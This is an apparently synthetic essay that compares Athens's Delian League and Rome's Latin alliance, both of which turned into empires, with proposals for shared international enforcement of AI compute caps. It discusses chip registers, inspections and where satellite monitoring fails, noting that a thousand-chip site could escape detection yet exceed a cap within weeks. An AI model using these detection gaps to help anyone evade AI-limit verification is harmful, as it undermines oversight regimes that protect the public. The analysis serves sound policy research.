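# Alliances and leagues that became empires under their strongest member, and what they suggest about shared enforcement of AI limits

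## Leagues, empires and the question about AI limits

A league is a standing alliance whose members keep their own governments and pool some forces, money or decisions for a common purpose. In most leagues the strongest member leads and usually commands the common forces. Some leaders came to rule their allies. In the fifth century BC, Athens came to rule the Greek cities that had joined it against Persia. Rome, the Aztec city of Tenochtitlan and Prussia came to rule former allies in other ways. Other leagues had a strong member at their head for generations without it coming to rule the rest.

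Historians have long argued over why some leagues became empires under their strongest member. The question now has practical importance because several proposals for restraining artificial intelligence would have states or firms enforce limits on one another, with no higher authority. They would form a league whose members were very unequal in strength.

### Hegemony and empire

In *Empires* (1986), the political scientist Michael Doyle distinguished leading other states from ruling them. A hegemonic power controls much or all of its allies' foreign policy but little or none of their domestic policy, while an imperial power controls both. An ally under hegemony may have to join the leader's wars, but it still chooses its own magistrates and sets its own taxes. Under empire, the magistrates may stay in office, but another state decides who they are or what they may do.

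Doyle defines empire by effective control. Wikisum's *Doyle*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, explains that a state has an empire wherever it holds the "effective political sovereignty" of another society, with or without a formal title to it. A league can therefore be an empire even if its treaty declares all members free and equal. According to the notes, Doyle wanted the control to last ten to twenty years, long enough for the weaker society to give up running its own affairs, so one successful threat is not enough. He also held that the weakness of the subject states needs explaining as much as the strength of the ruling one. Histories written from the capital tend to neglect that weakness.

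The line between hegemony and empire is harder to draw in practice. Doyle titled a chapter "Athens and Sparta: Empire and Hegemony", and World History Encyclopedia makes the same contrast. It says Sparta led a league but had little interest in its members' domestic politics, while Athens forced supervised democracies on allies who were supposedly independent. But Thucydides, the Athenian general who wrote the history of the war between the two cities, reports that Sparta, though it took no tribute (payment owed to the leader under threat of force), made sure that oligarchies friendly to itself governed its allies. If the democracies Athens imposed count as evidence of empire, these oligarchies should too, unless there is a reason to treat them differently. The difference is probably one of degree, and depends on how many cities the leader interfered with, how closely it watched them, and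 what it did to a city that changed its constitution anyway.

Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, proposed a test based on the structure of the relationship rather than the amount of control. In their account, an empire rules through local intermediaries and has a distinct bargain with each subject community. Divide and rule then replaces the balance of power, because subjects who each have their own terms with the centre have less in common to defend. By this test, a league starts to turn imperial when its members stop settling matters among themselves and each begins to deal separately with the leader, which may happen well before the leader interferes with any member's constitution. This makes the test better than Doyle's for spotting the change early, though Doyle's is better for deciding whether it has taken place.

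### What AI limits are, and what enforcing them involves

AI limits are agreed restrictions on building or using advanced AI. Many proposals would impose them by regulating compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) it performs. Each FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

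*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four would ban training above a compute cap, and their caps run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest cap. It would also require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP, keep nearly all AI chips in inspected facilities, and allow sanctions against states that stay out.

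Compute attracts this attention because it is physical. A person can memorise an algorithm and take it elsewhere, but chips are expensive and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that only ASML builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the fast memory used with them. Inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle track each new chip from the production line to the data centre.

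Existing chips are a bigger difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect further research to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. Such chips are easier to find when many are kept together. Ten thousand chips of the H100 class, a common Nvidia AI chip, draw about 10 megawatts and need a conspicuous cooling plant. A thousand need only the sort of cooling equipment found on a hospital or hotel, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This was a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

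Satellites would probably overlook a site with a thousand H100 chips, yet it could exceed the strictest of the proposed caps, 10²⁴ operations, in about 23 days. This assumes the chips run at half their maximum speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second each in the number format usual for training. Sixteen chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow together outside inspected facilities, would take about four years.

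So enforcement on this scale needs inspectors inside buildings, registers of who owns which chips, informants, and some spying, as well as satellites. It also needs someone with the authority to keep revising the cap, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and a cap that was safe one year may be too loose a few years later. Whoever controls those revisions has a good deal of power over everyone else's industry.

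Koopmanschap and Barten cover how to detect violations but not how to punish them. They leave open who would run the regime, what would trigger a response to a violation and how the parties would settle disputes, though they say these matters determine whether the technical measures can work at all. Most of the literature they review is about chips. The long history of leagues is a better source on institutions.

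Under shared enforcement of AI limits, several independent states or firms detect and punish violations, with no single ruler above them. The alternative is central rule, in which one state, firm or body can impose its decisions on all the others and they cannot remove it. A league with a strong leader lies somewhere between the two and may drift toward central rule.

Governments have so far taken only small steps. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later, the US Treasury Secretary announced a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits how large a system either country may train. Research on checking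 such promises is further along than the promises themselves. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese authors, describe approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and concede that the mechanisms differ in maturity.

Companies are the other candidates for membership. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for developers to slow the rate at which their models improve, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation. Dario Amodei, who wrote both, runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf agreed that an unregulated race is dangerous but objected to the plan coming from Amodei, whose company, he noted, is currently winning that race. An ally of Athens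 could have raised much the same doubt about who should command the fleet. The objection doesn't show that the plan is bad, but it does mean that the plan needs to be judged partly by how it would affect the position of the leading firm.

### Too little control or too much

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk "Can goodness compete?", given in San Francisco in July 2025, shows why one might want something between a free-for-all and a single ruler. Competition rewards power, which is different from goodness. If sacrificing something valuable for power always improves the odds of winning, a long enough competition without restraints favours whoever sacrifices most.

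Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first is the ordinary arms race, in which both sides build large arsenals but would prefer smaller ones. Because both lose by continuing, they can strike a bargain if each trusts the other to keep it. The second, harder problem is a competitor that wants growth and power for their own sake. It loses nothing by racing, so the others have no bargain to offer it. They can only prevent such a competitor from arising or growing too strong, which might require enforced limits on military build-up, technology, and even the kinds of agents anyone may create. Carlsmith feared such control too, because it could lead to totalitarian rule or a world where nobody may try anything new. Still, he tentatively thought that the best futures need a good deal of restraint on competition.

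He allowed that a world of pure power-seekers might turn out less bleak than it sounds. He was writing about the very long run, including the settlement of other galaxies, but the same dilemma arises on the much smaller scale of a treaty about data centres. Without limits, a developer that skips precautions may get ahead of one that takes them. Enforcing limits requires someone who can enter a developer's buildings and shut down its machines, and whoever can do that to every developer is already close to ruling them.

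Shared enforcement seems to offer a middle way, with control that no one party fully holds. How well it works should depend on which of Carlsmith's two problems the members face. If all of them would gladly leave the race, they need little more than inspections they can trust. If one of them wants to win the race, the league must be able to stop that member. The member most likely to succeed is the strongest, and leagues have commonly relied on the strongest member's forces. Shared enforcement might then only delay central rule. The delay could still be worthwhile, depending on how long it lasted and how people used it.

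### Three readings of the record and five questions

One view is that unequal leagues by their nature become empires, because forces and money go increasingly to the member that already has the most. Another is that members can prevent this if they keep their own forces and have institutions that the leader cannot simply override. A third is that a league needs a dominant member to work, and that leagues without one tend to fail because their members shirk and quarrel.

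All three can point to real cases, so it helps to put the same questions to every league, ancient or proposed.

1. Who holds the means of force? In a Greek league this meant ships and trained crews. Under AI limits it would mean compute, and also the capability lead, which is how far the most advanced developer is ahead of the next in time or in measured performance. Ordinary armies would still matter.

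2. Who sets the contributions and judges disputes? A council in which every member has a vote is worth little if the leader's officials assess the payments and the leader's courts hear the complaints. For AI the equivalent powers are those of fixing the cap and of declaring that somebody has broken it.

3. Do the rules bind the leader? Inspectors who can enter every data centre except the leader's would widen the capability lead while appearing to police it.

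4. Can a member leave? Exit, the ability to go without suffering attack or ruin, is an ally's plainest protection against a leader that asks for too much. It is also an awkward thing to grant under AI limits, since a state that leaves can start building what the others have given up. The designers of such an agreement have good reasons to make leaving costly, and a leader with ambitions would want the same.

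5. Is there a rival power to turn to? An ally that can find another protector has something to bargain with. But a rival also gives the leader a reason, or an excuse, to tighten its hold, and a rival that stays outside an agreement on AI can go on training whatever it likes.

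## Athens and its allies: the strongest case that leagues become empires

The league that Athens led against Persia grew out of an earlier one under Sparta. In 481 BC, with a Persian invasion coming, a number of Greek cities swore to resist it together, forming what historians call the Hellenic League. Sparta, the strongest power on land, commanded at sea as well, although Athens had by far the largest fleet. The allies defeated the Persians at Salamis in 480 and at Plataea in 479, then carried the war across the Aegean towards the Greek cities of Asia Minor.

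Sparta gave up the lead within about a year. Its commander, Pausanias, had made the allies hate him, and Thucydides relates in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that they put themselves under Athens of their own accord. The Spartans sent a replacement, but the allies would not accept him, and Sparta sent nobody after that. The Spartans feared that service abroad would corrupt other commanders as it had Pausanias, wanted to be rid of the Persian war, and thought the Athenians competent and friendly. Herodotus, by contrast, attributed Sparta's withdrawal more to Athenian manipulation than to Spartan goodwill, as Low notes in *The Athenian Empire* (2008).

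### The founding of the Delian League

The new alliance, now called the Delian League, dates from 478 BC. It kept its treasury and held its congresses on the sacred island of Delos. The Athenians decided which cities should provide ships and which should provide money, and the Athenian Aristides set the amounts. Athenian officials called the Treasurers of the Greeks received the money, and Athenians commanded the fleet. Even so, Thucydides describes the early members as independent allies who acted on the decisions of a common congress.

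Ancient writers disagree about what the members had promised. Thucydides gives the league a limited aim, to make up for the Greeks' losses by ravaging the Persian king's land. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work of Aristotle's school, the members swore to have the same friends and enemies and threw lumps of iron into the sea. Historians usually take this to mean that the oath would hold until the iron floated, that is, for ever. The difference matters to a member that wants to leave, because an alliance to make up for losses might reasonably end once the Greeks had made up for them, but an oath to share all friends and enemies has no natural end.

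Thucydides puts the first assessment at 460 talents a year. A talent was about 26 kilograms of silver, or 6,000 drachmas, and a rower at that time earned a third or a half of a drachma a day. The figure is hard to accept as it stands, because the yearly records that survive from the 450s onwards, when the league was larger, usually add up to less than 400 talents. Some historians suppose that the 460 included the value of the ships. Moses Finley, whose essay opens Low's collection, rejected this. He argued that a cash target made little sense because Aristides was assembling a fleet, and no ancient writer gives a total for the ships.

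### Naxos and Thasos

The league's first campaigns served Athens well. Under the Athenian general Cimon, it took Eion, a Persian stronghold in Thrace, and enslaved the inhabitants. It did the same on the island of Scyros, where there were no Persians, and Athenians settled the land. It fought Carystus, a Greek city on Euboea that had not joined, and forced it to come to terms. When the island of Naxos later tried to leave, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides says Naxos was the first allied city to lose its freedom contrary to the agreement.

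When Athens forced Naxos to stay in the league, it was holding an ally to its oath in the middle of a war, which is not yet empire. The other allies may have minded less at the time than Thucydides did afterwards. Russell Meiggs, in a 1943 article that Low reprints, pointed out that Persia was still dangerous and that Naxos, the largest island of the Cyclades, could have done great harm in Persian hands. The league also stayed popular, and Greek cities along the southern coast of Asia Minor joined it gladly a few years later.

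That defence became weaker after the battle of the Eurymedon, no later than 466, when the league destroyed a Persian fleet of 200 ships. The league had now done most of what it set out to do, but it carried on as before. In 465 Thasos, a rich island in the north Aegean, quarrelled with Athens over some trading posts and a gold mine on the mainland opposite. It left the league and held out against a siege for more than two years. Athens then made it pull down its walls, hand over its fleet, pay an indemnity and give up the mine. The dispute had nothing to do with Persia. P. J. Rhodes, in *From League to Empire* (1993), judges that Athens was pursuing its own interests against Thasos and drew the allies in.

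The Thasians had turned to Sparta for protection. Sparta promised to invade Athenian territory, but a great earthquake in 464 and a revolt of the helots, the serfs who worked Sparta's land, kept the Spartans at home.

### Ships into money

Thucydides blames the allies themselves for losing the ability to resist Athens. He says most revolts began over arrears of money or ships, or over a failure to serve, because the Athenians insisted on everything they were owed from people who were not used to continuous hard work. Most of the allies disliked leaving home, so they arranged to pay money instead of providing ships, a change historians call commutation. Athens spent the money on its own navy, and allies that later revolted lacked the resources and experience for a war.

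The cost of keeping ships at sea helps explain their choice. A trireme, the standard warship, needed about 200 men, nearly all of them rowers. At half a drachma each, they cost 100 drachmas a day, or 3,000 drachmas (half a talent) a month. A city with ten ships at sea therefore spent 5 talents a month. Planeaux (2016) calculates in *The Delian League, Part 2* that this came to 30 talents over a six-month sailing season.

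Very few cities paid close to that much tribute. According to Finley, from 431 to 428 Cyzicus paid about 9 talents a year, Lampsacus about 10 and Byzantium 15 or 16. From the 440s, Naxos paid 6⅔ talents, enough to keep just over two ships at sea for six months. A city with a fleet also had to build and repair it. Nobody knows what a trireme cost, but historians often guess between one and two talents, for a ship that might last twenty years.

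The comparison makes commutation look somewhat cheaper than it was. A squadron did not spend six months at sea every year, and its crews' wages went mostly to the city's own people, while tribute money left the city for good. Successful campaigns also brought in plunder. Finley gave these objections little weight, arguing that allied rowers could find work in the Athenian fleet and that there is little evidence of plunder apart from the Eurymedon. He may have dismissed plunder too quickly, since Hunter Rawlings, in the same collection, takes it as known that the campaigns against Persia yielded a great deal. But plunder was uncertain, whereas crews expected their pay every month, and by the start of the Peloponnesian War in 431 the rate had risen as high as a drachma a day.

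Triremes were also useful only for war, so a city that no longer decided for itself when to fight had little reason to keep them. Rowing one well took constant practice, so a city that gave up its ships soon lost its trained crews too. Paying Athens instead of supplying ships saved the cities money and trouble, but it also strengthened the navy that Athens could use to punish them.

Athens had to agree to take money in place of ships. The tribute was often worth less than the ships had been, but Finley thought Athens willingly accepted the loss to have a fleet entirely its own. The biographer Plutarch, writing some five centuries later, attributed the policy to Cimon. He wrote that other generals fined and punished allies who failed to send crews, while Cimon let them send money instead. If Plutarch was right, the Athenians did more than accept what lazy allies offered them. Meiggs suspected,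 however, that Plutarch's only evidence for this was the chapter of Thucydides.

By about 450, give or take a few years, only three allies, Samos, Chios and Lesbos, still had navies of any size. Several islands near Athens, including Naxos and Paros, are missing from the surviving payment records of 454 to 450. They may still have been sending ships instead of money, but Meiggs thought it more likely that they were refusing to pay.

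### The treasury and the peace with Persia

In the late 460s Athens fell out with Sparta, left the old Hellenic League and went to war with Sparta's allies. Athens' own allies had to fight too, though the war had nothing to do with their purpose in joining the league. Some fought against Aegina, and others fought a Spartan army at Tanagra. At the same time, a league fleet was helping a rebellion against Persia in Egypt, where it was defeated in 454. Thucydides reports that nearly all of its roughly 250 ships were lost, though one later Greek writer puts the original force at only forty.

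By 454 Athens had moved the league's treasury from Delos to its own acropolis. Planeaux reports that the Samians proposed the move and thinks the most likely reason was the disaster in Egypt. A treasury on a small island was an easy target for a Persian fleet. Finley warned against treating the move as a turning point, since Athenians had managed the money from the start. But the move ended whatever protection the allies had gained from keeping their savings on neutral ground.

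It also gave historians their best evidence. From 454/3 (the Athenian year ran from summer to summer) the Athenians set aside a sixtieth of each city's tribute for the goddess Athena and carved the amounts on stone, so a share of 100 drachmas means a tribute of one talent. *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire* (Lambert 2017) describes the first stone, which is nearly four metres high. Large parts of the lists are missing, and historians' counts of the cities vary. Meiggs estimated about 135 paying cities in 454/3 and 175 in 449. Planeaux gives 208 for the first year, with a total of 498 talents, but this is hard to reconcile with Low's statement that no single year's record has more than 190 cities.

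Fighting with Persia stopped around 450, after a last campaign in Cyprus. Later Greeks believed that an Athenian named Callias had negotiated a formal peace, but Thucydides never mentions one, and the fourth-century historian Theopompus called it a fake. Scholars still disagree, although Rhodes cites a count in which three-quarters of those who have written on the question accept the treaty. Whether a treaty existed made little difference to the allies, because the end of hostilities, as Lambert puts it, removed the league's original purpose.

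Athens may have suspended the tribute for a year, since no list seems to exist for 449/8, but the payments then resumed. There was a respectable argument for continuing them. A city could raise an army in a few weeks, but a navy took years to build and train, and if the fleet broke up the Persians might come back. Athenian patrols also kept pirates down and sea routes open. But the same argument could be made every year, and only Athens could say when the danger had passed. In 428 envoys from Mytilene, the chief city of Lesbos, told the Spartans that they had become afraid when they saw Athens grow less interested in fighting Persia and more interested in subjecting its allies. The speech isn't neutral testimony, because the envoys were asking for help with a revolt and Thucydides composed the version we have, but it does fit the order of events.

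The cities of Euboea revolted in 446, and Pericles, the leading Athenian politician, commanded the force that reconquered them. Athens drove out the whole population of one of the cities, Hestiaea. In the winter of 446/5 Athens and Sparta agreed to the Thirty Years' Peace, which in effect left the allies under Athenian control.

### How Athens controlled the cities

Inscriptions show what happened to a city after a failed revolt. The earliest good example is Erythrae, on the coast of Asia Minor, which Athens recovered around 452 from tyrants with Persian connections. Athenian overseers and the commander of an Athenian garrison set up a democratic council there, and the commander helped approve later councils. The new councillors swore not to revolt from the Athenian people or their allies. At Chalcis on Euboea, probably in 446, the oath was to Athens alone. Some historians have drawn large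 conclusions from the omission of the allies. Meiggs thought this unwise, because the oath Samos swore in 439 mentions them again.

When Athens imposed a constitution on an allied city, it usually chose democracy, which many of the poorer citizens may have welcomed. But it did not always insist on democracy. At Miletus it tolerated an oligarchy for some years, until the oligarchs turned on both the common people and Athens.

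Athenian settlers cost less than garrisons and were harder to remove. Finley estimated that perhaps 10,000 Athenians, most of them poor, received land in allied territory or rents from it over the whole period, which made eight to ten per cent of the citizen body direct beneficiaries. The tribute lists seem to reflect the settlers' arrival. Andros paid 12 talents in 450 and 6 from 449, and Meiggs explained the drop as compensation for land that Athens had taken. Rich Athenians also acquired estates abroad, although Greek cities normally let only their own citizens own land. One of them, Oionias, had property on Euboea that fetched more than 81 talents at auction. The allies still remembered this when Athens founded a second league in 378/7, and Athens had to promise that no Athenian would own land in their territory.

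Athens also required certain serious cases from the allied cities to be tried before Athenian juries. The *Constitution of the Athenians* gives the number of Athenian officials serving abroad as 700. Finley saw no good reason to doubt this figure, and observed that it was a proportionally larger administration than Rome had in its provinces. Some of these officials were stationed at the Hellespont, the strait through which grain ships came from the Black Sea. In the 420s the city of Methone had to register with them before it could import a fixed quantity of grain from Byzantium.

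Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree about tribute of Delian League ("Kleinias' decree")* is a translation of the fullest surviving rules for collecting tribute. Each city had to write the sum it was sending on a tablet and close it with an official seal, so that the men carrying the money could not steal any of it. The council in Athens opened the tablet and checked it against the payment. After the spring festival the treasurers told the assembly which cities had paid in full and which had not, and four Athenians sailed out to collect the arrears, two of them in a fast warship. Any Athenian or ally could bring a charge of cheating over the tribute, and the Athenian council heard the case.

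Another decree ordered the allies to use Athenian coins, weights and measures. Every city had to put up a copy, and archaeologists have found pieces in several places around the Aegean. The decree would have made tribute easier to count, but Low says it may have been mainly a display of power, and she finds little sign that the allies obeyed it.

### Samos, Mytilene and Melos

Samos, Chios and Lesbos were the only allies that still had fleets. When Samos fought a war with Miletus, Athens sided with Miletus, replaced the Samian oligarchy with a democracy and left a garrison. The Samians revolted in 440 with some seventy warships. Athens sent perhaps 150 and called on Chios and Lesbos, which contributed 25 ships in the first year and 30 in the second. After an eight-month siege, Samos surrendered its fleet and agreed to pay an indemnity. Chios and Lesbos had helped to destroy the only other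 allied navy that might one day have helped them. Finley calculated that the campaign cost them 12 to 15 talents a month in wages, and they received no share of the indemnity.

Mytilene revolted in 428, three years into the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta, and surrendered the following year. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of the city, then changed its mind the next day and sent a second ship to catch the one carrying the order. Athens took the fleet and most of the land, which the islanders went on farming for Athenian landlords. That left Chios as the only ally with a navy.

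The war was expensive, and in 425/4 BC Athens raised the tribute. The only reason given in the decree, published by Attic Inscriptions Online in *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League*, is that the tribute had become too little. Athenian assessors were to set the new rates, and an Athenian court was to deal with disputes. No city could pay less than before unless its land was too poor. Paros went from 18 talents to 30, Naxos from 6⅔ to 15, Chalcis from 3 to 10 and Eretria from 3 to 15. The total came to at least 1,460 talents, more than three times the first assessment in 478 BC.

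The Athenians probably collected much less. By Low's estimate, the list may have included as many as 410 cities, more than twice the number that ever paid in one year. It included the island of Melos, assessed at 15 talents, although Melos had never joined the league. In 416 Athens sent an expedition to make it join. The Melians refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

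Athens lost most of its fleet in Sicily in 413. Many allies, Chios among the first, revolted in 412, and Sparta built a navy with Persian money. Athens surrendered in 404, ending both the war and the empire.

### Did the league slide into empire?

Some historians think that the Athenians intended to build an empire from the beginning, rather than sliding into one. The argument depends partly on the Greek word *proschêma*, which Thucydides uses for the league's plan to ravage the king's land. Crawley translates it as "professed object", Smith as "avowed object" and Dale as "pretext".

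Hunter Rawlings, in a 1977 article in Low's collection, argued that "pretext" is the closest translation. Herodotus and Thucydides regularly use the Greek word for a false claim that covers a real intention, which they normally state close by. Here Thucydides does not, so Rawlings looked for it in the narrative that follows. Of the first four campaigns, one is against Persians and two are against Greeks. Thucydides never shows the league ravaging Persian land, although it certainly did. He gives the great victory at the Eurymedon a single sentence and the revolt of Thasos a long paragraph. Rawlings concluded that Thucydides wanted his readers to see power over other Greeks as an Athenian aim from 478.

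This is a persuasive reading of Thucydides but weaker evidence of what the Athenians intended, because he was a small child or not yet born in 478 and wrote knowing what followed. Ancient History 101's *The Athenian Empire*, an interview with the historian Christy Constantakopoulou, makes the same point about all the surviving accounts. The Athenians also fought Persia for nearly thirty years, at the Eurymedon, in Egypt and in Cyprus, and lost a great many men, which suggests the war was more than a pretext. They may well have wanted both to beat Persia and to lead the Greeks, and in 478 those aims did not conflict.

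Rhodes takes a middle position of this kind. In his view, the league of 478 was an alliance of willing members who took their independence for granted, and its aims included protecting free Greeks and liberating the rest. But he finds that in the campaigns of the 470s, Athens was already pursuing its own advantage as prominently as the war against Persia.

Scholars have also disagreed about how fast the league became an empire, and the dispute depends on the shapes of two letters. Many Athenian decrees have lost the line that gave their date. Scholars used to date them by the letter sigma, which stonecutters first carved with three strokes and later with four, and by an early form of rho with a tail. Since no securely dated text later than about 445 had the old sigma, they assumed that every decree with it was earlier than that. On this basis Meiggs argued that imperialism began in the 460s,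 that Athens developed its main instruments of control in the 450s, and that the league had become an empire by 446/5.

Harold Mattingly challenged the dating rule from the 1960s onwards, arguing that a stonecutter might simply be old-fashioned. He moved many of the harshest decrees to the 420s. In his view, nearly all the evidence for a developed system of control came from the Peloponnesian War, though the move towards it had begun with the war with Samos. Most scholars resisted him for decades. Then a new reading dated a damaged treaty with Egesta, a city in Sicily, to 418/17, although it has both of the old letters. Low thinks Mattingly was almost certainly right about the rule, but adds that a decree that could be late isn't necessarily late. Attic Inscriptions Online now dates the decree on collecting tribute, one of those in dispute, to 425/4 or a little after.

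If Mattingly was right about the dates of most of the decrees, fear of Sparta and the cost of the war did more to produce the imperial administration than Meiggs allowed. The sieges of Naxos and Thasos and the disappearance of the allied fleets keep their dates, however, because we know of them from Thucydides. Mattingly himself still dated the settlement at Erythrae to the 450s. Athens was therefore forcing cities to stay in the league long before it regulated their coinage.

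Finley thought it a mistake to look for one moment before which there was no empire. "Slide" is a fair word for the growth of officials, courts and regulations, but the coercion began early. Athens forced Carystus to join the league and Naxos to stay in it within the first ten years or so. The biggest change between the 470s and the 440s was the decline in the allies' ability to refuse. Even if some Athenians wanted an empire in 478, they could hardly have ruled the Aegean while the larger islands had their own fleets. The case that unequal leagues turn into empires therefore rests on the allies' switch from supplying ships to paying money, whatever the Athenians intended at first. That switch would have put the allies at the mercy of any leader, whether ambitious or merely anxious.

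### The five questions in 478 and 431

In 478 Athens had the biggest fleet, but several maritime allies also had squadrons, with crews who had recently fought. By 431 only Chios and Lesbos still did. Athens was then collecting about 600 talents a year from the allies, according to a figure Thucydides attributes to Pericles, and its reserve had at one time reached 9,700 talents. An ally that wanted to rebuild its navy would have had to find the money after paying tribute, and train crews without Athens noticing.

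An Athenian, Aristides, set the allies' contributions from the start, apparently without complaint. He had a reputation for fairness, and the allies could object in a congress. Planeaux dates the decline of the congress to the years after the peace with Persia. By 431 the Athenian assembly and council made the decisions, and Athenian juries heard the appeals.

Few rules bound Athens even at the beginning, and by 431 it answered to nobody in the league. It was supposed to act on the decisions of the congress and had sworn the same oath as everyone else. But no ally audited the treasurers, and there is no record of a procedure for removing an Athenian commander. The allies had just got rid of Pausanias by refusing to obey him and turning to Athens, and perhaps they assumed they could do the same again.

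In 478 no member had yet tried to leave the league. The oath was probably permanent, but because the cities had their own fleets, keeping it depended partly on trust. By 431 Naxos, Thasos, Samos and the cities of Euboea had all tried to leave and failed. Thucydides has Pericles tell the assembly that the empire is like a tyranny, perhaps wrong to have taken and certainly dangerous to give up. Low cautions that we cannot know whether an Athenian politician would have said this in public.

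In 478 the allies could hardly find another protector, since Persia was the enemy and Sparta had just gone home. Sparta later failed to help Thasos, and in 446/5 it recognised Athens's position in return for peace. When war broke out in 431, Sparta presented itself as the liberator of the Greeks, which gave discontented allies somebody to turn to and gave Athens a reason to watch them more closely. Mytilene turned to Sparta in 428, but the Spartan fleet arrived too late. A Spartan army under the general Brasidas marched overland to Thrace, and several cities there went over to it in 424 and 423. Allies that only a fleet could reach had to wait for Spartan help until 412, when Athens had lost its ships in Sicily and Sparta was about to get Persian money to build its own.

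## Rome, Tenochtitlan and Prussia: other routes to the same end

The allies of Athens lost the means to resist when they began paying money instead of sending ships. But keeping their own forces and paying the leader no cash does not always keep a league's members independent. Rome ruled its allies in Italy for about 250 years, even though they paid it no regular tribute and sent their own soldiers to its wars.

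### Rome and the Latins

In the early fifth century BC Rome was the largest of several dozen towns in Latium, the country south of the Tiber, whose people spoke Latin and worshipped at common shrines. Its treaty with the others traditionally dates from 493 BC. According to the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus, writing almost five centuries later, Romans and Latins agreed to keep the peace for as long as heaven and earth stayed in their places. Each side would help the other in war with all its strength, and they would share the plunder equally. Neither could add or remove a clause without the other's consent. Cicero remembered a bronze column in the Forum inscribed with the treaty, so Dionysius probably didn't invent the treaty, though its date is less certain.

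The two parties to this treaty were Rome and all the other Latins together, so an equal share of the plunder probably meant half for Rome and half for everyone else. Who commanded is less clear. A fragment from a Roman antiquarian's lost work mentions years in which Rome had to provide the general, and some historians infer that the Latins provided him in other years.

The balance shifted as Rome grew. In 396 BC it captured Veii, a large Etruscan city about fifteen kilometres away, and gave much of the land to its own citizens. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Samnites of the central Apennines defeated the people of Capua, farther south, around 343 BC, and the Capuans then persuaded Rome to abandon its treaty with the Samnites and fight them. The Romans brought their Latin allies into the war. After three years Rome made peace with the Samnites, to the dismay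 of the Latins, and by 340 this final quarrel had led to war between Rome and the Latins.

According to Livy, the main Roman historian of the period, the Latins first sent envoys to demand that one of the two consuls and half the Senate be Latin. Many historians suspect that he, or the writers he relied on, borrowed this from the demands of the Italian allies in 91 BC. If the story is true, the Latins had already given up on an alliance of equals and wanted an equal share in a single state.

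Rome won in 338 BC and dealt with each town separately. Livy lists the terms. Lanuvium, Aricia and two other towns received full Roman citizenship. Velitrae, which had rebelled before, lost its walls, and its senators had to move beyond the Tiber. Antium lost its warships, and the Romans fixed the rams to the speakers' platform in the Forum. Tibur and Praeneste lost land but remained allies. Rome forbade the rest of the Latin towns to intermarry, trade or hold councils with one another.

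By Nexon and Wright's test, a league turns imperial once each member deals separately with the leader, which describes Rome and the Latins from 338 BC almost exactly. Doyle's test would give a later date, because the towns that stayed allies still chose their own magistrates and kept their own laws. But after 338 the Latins had no assembly where they could object together.

### Soldiers instead of tribute

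Over the next seventy years or so, Rome defeated most of the other peoples of the Italian peninsula and made separate treaties with them. It called them all *socii*, or allies. ACOUP's *How to Roman Republic 101, Addenda* (2023), a blog post on the system, describes the word as something of a euphemism, because these alliances were no longer equal. Rome often took land from the communities it beat, and by the third century its citizens made up about 40 per cent of the total, far more than any single ally. According to the post, the empire probably grew out of a series of local decisions rather than a plan.

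The best figures come from the Greek historian Polybius. In 225 BC, with an army of Gauls marching south, Rome asked its allies for lists of their men of military age. Polybius's numbers add up to about 768,000 men, of whom 325,000, or 42 per cent, were Romans or Campanians. Most Campanians had a form of Roman citizenship without the vote. The next largest groups were the Latins, with 85,000 men, and the Samnites, with 77,000. Polybius may have counted the soldiers already in the legions twice, in which case the true Roman share was a little lower.

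The allies did more than their share of the fighting. That year the two consuls' armies and the reserve at Rome had about 43,500 Romans and 64,000 allies. Rome relied on its allies for three-fifths of these soldiers, so it had good reason to treat them carefully, and in some ways it did. It mostly left their local government alone, fed their troops and gave them part of the plunder. But each ally paid its own contingent, and the consuls appointed the senior officers. The allied towns had trained soldiers, but their only regular way to combine them was in a Roman army.

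Hannibal, the Carthaginian general, tried to break up Rome's alliance system by offering the allies their freedom. After he destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, Capua and much of the south went over to him, but the Latins and most of central Italy did not. In 209 BC twelve of the thirty Latin colonies, towns that Rome had founded with Roman and Latin settlers, said they had no more men or money to give. The other eighteen did not join them. If they had, Rome might have had to negotiate. Five years later Rome made the twelve send double contingents and pay a small annual tax.

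The allies did not combine on a large scale until 91 BC, after an assassin killed Livius Drusus, a Roman politician who had proposed to make them citizens. The war that followed is called the Social War, from *socii*, the Latin word for allies. The rebels founded a state with its capital at Corfinium, elected two consuls, and struck coins showing an Italian bull goring a Roman wolf. They had fought beside the legions for generations and were very hard to beat. According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, they were defeated militarily but won their main demand. By 87 BC, everyone in peninsular Italy had the right to apply for Roman citizenship.

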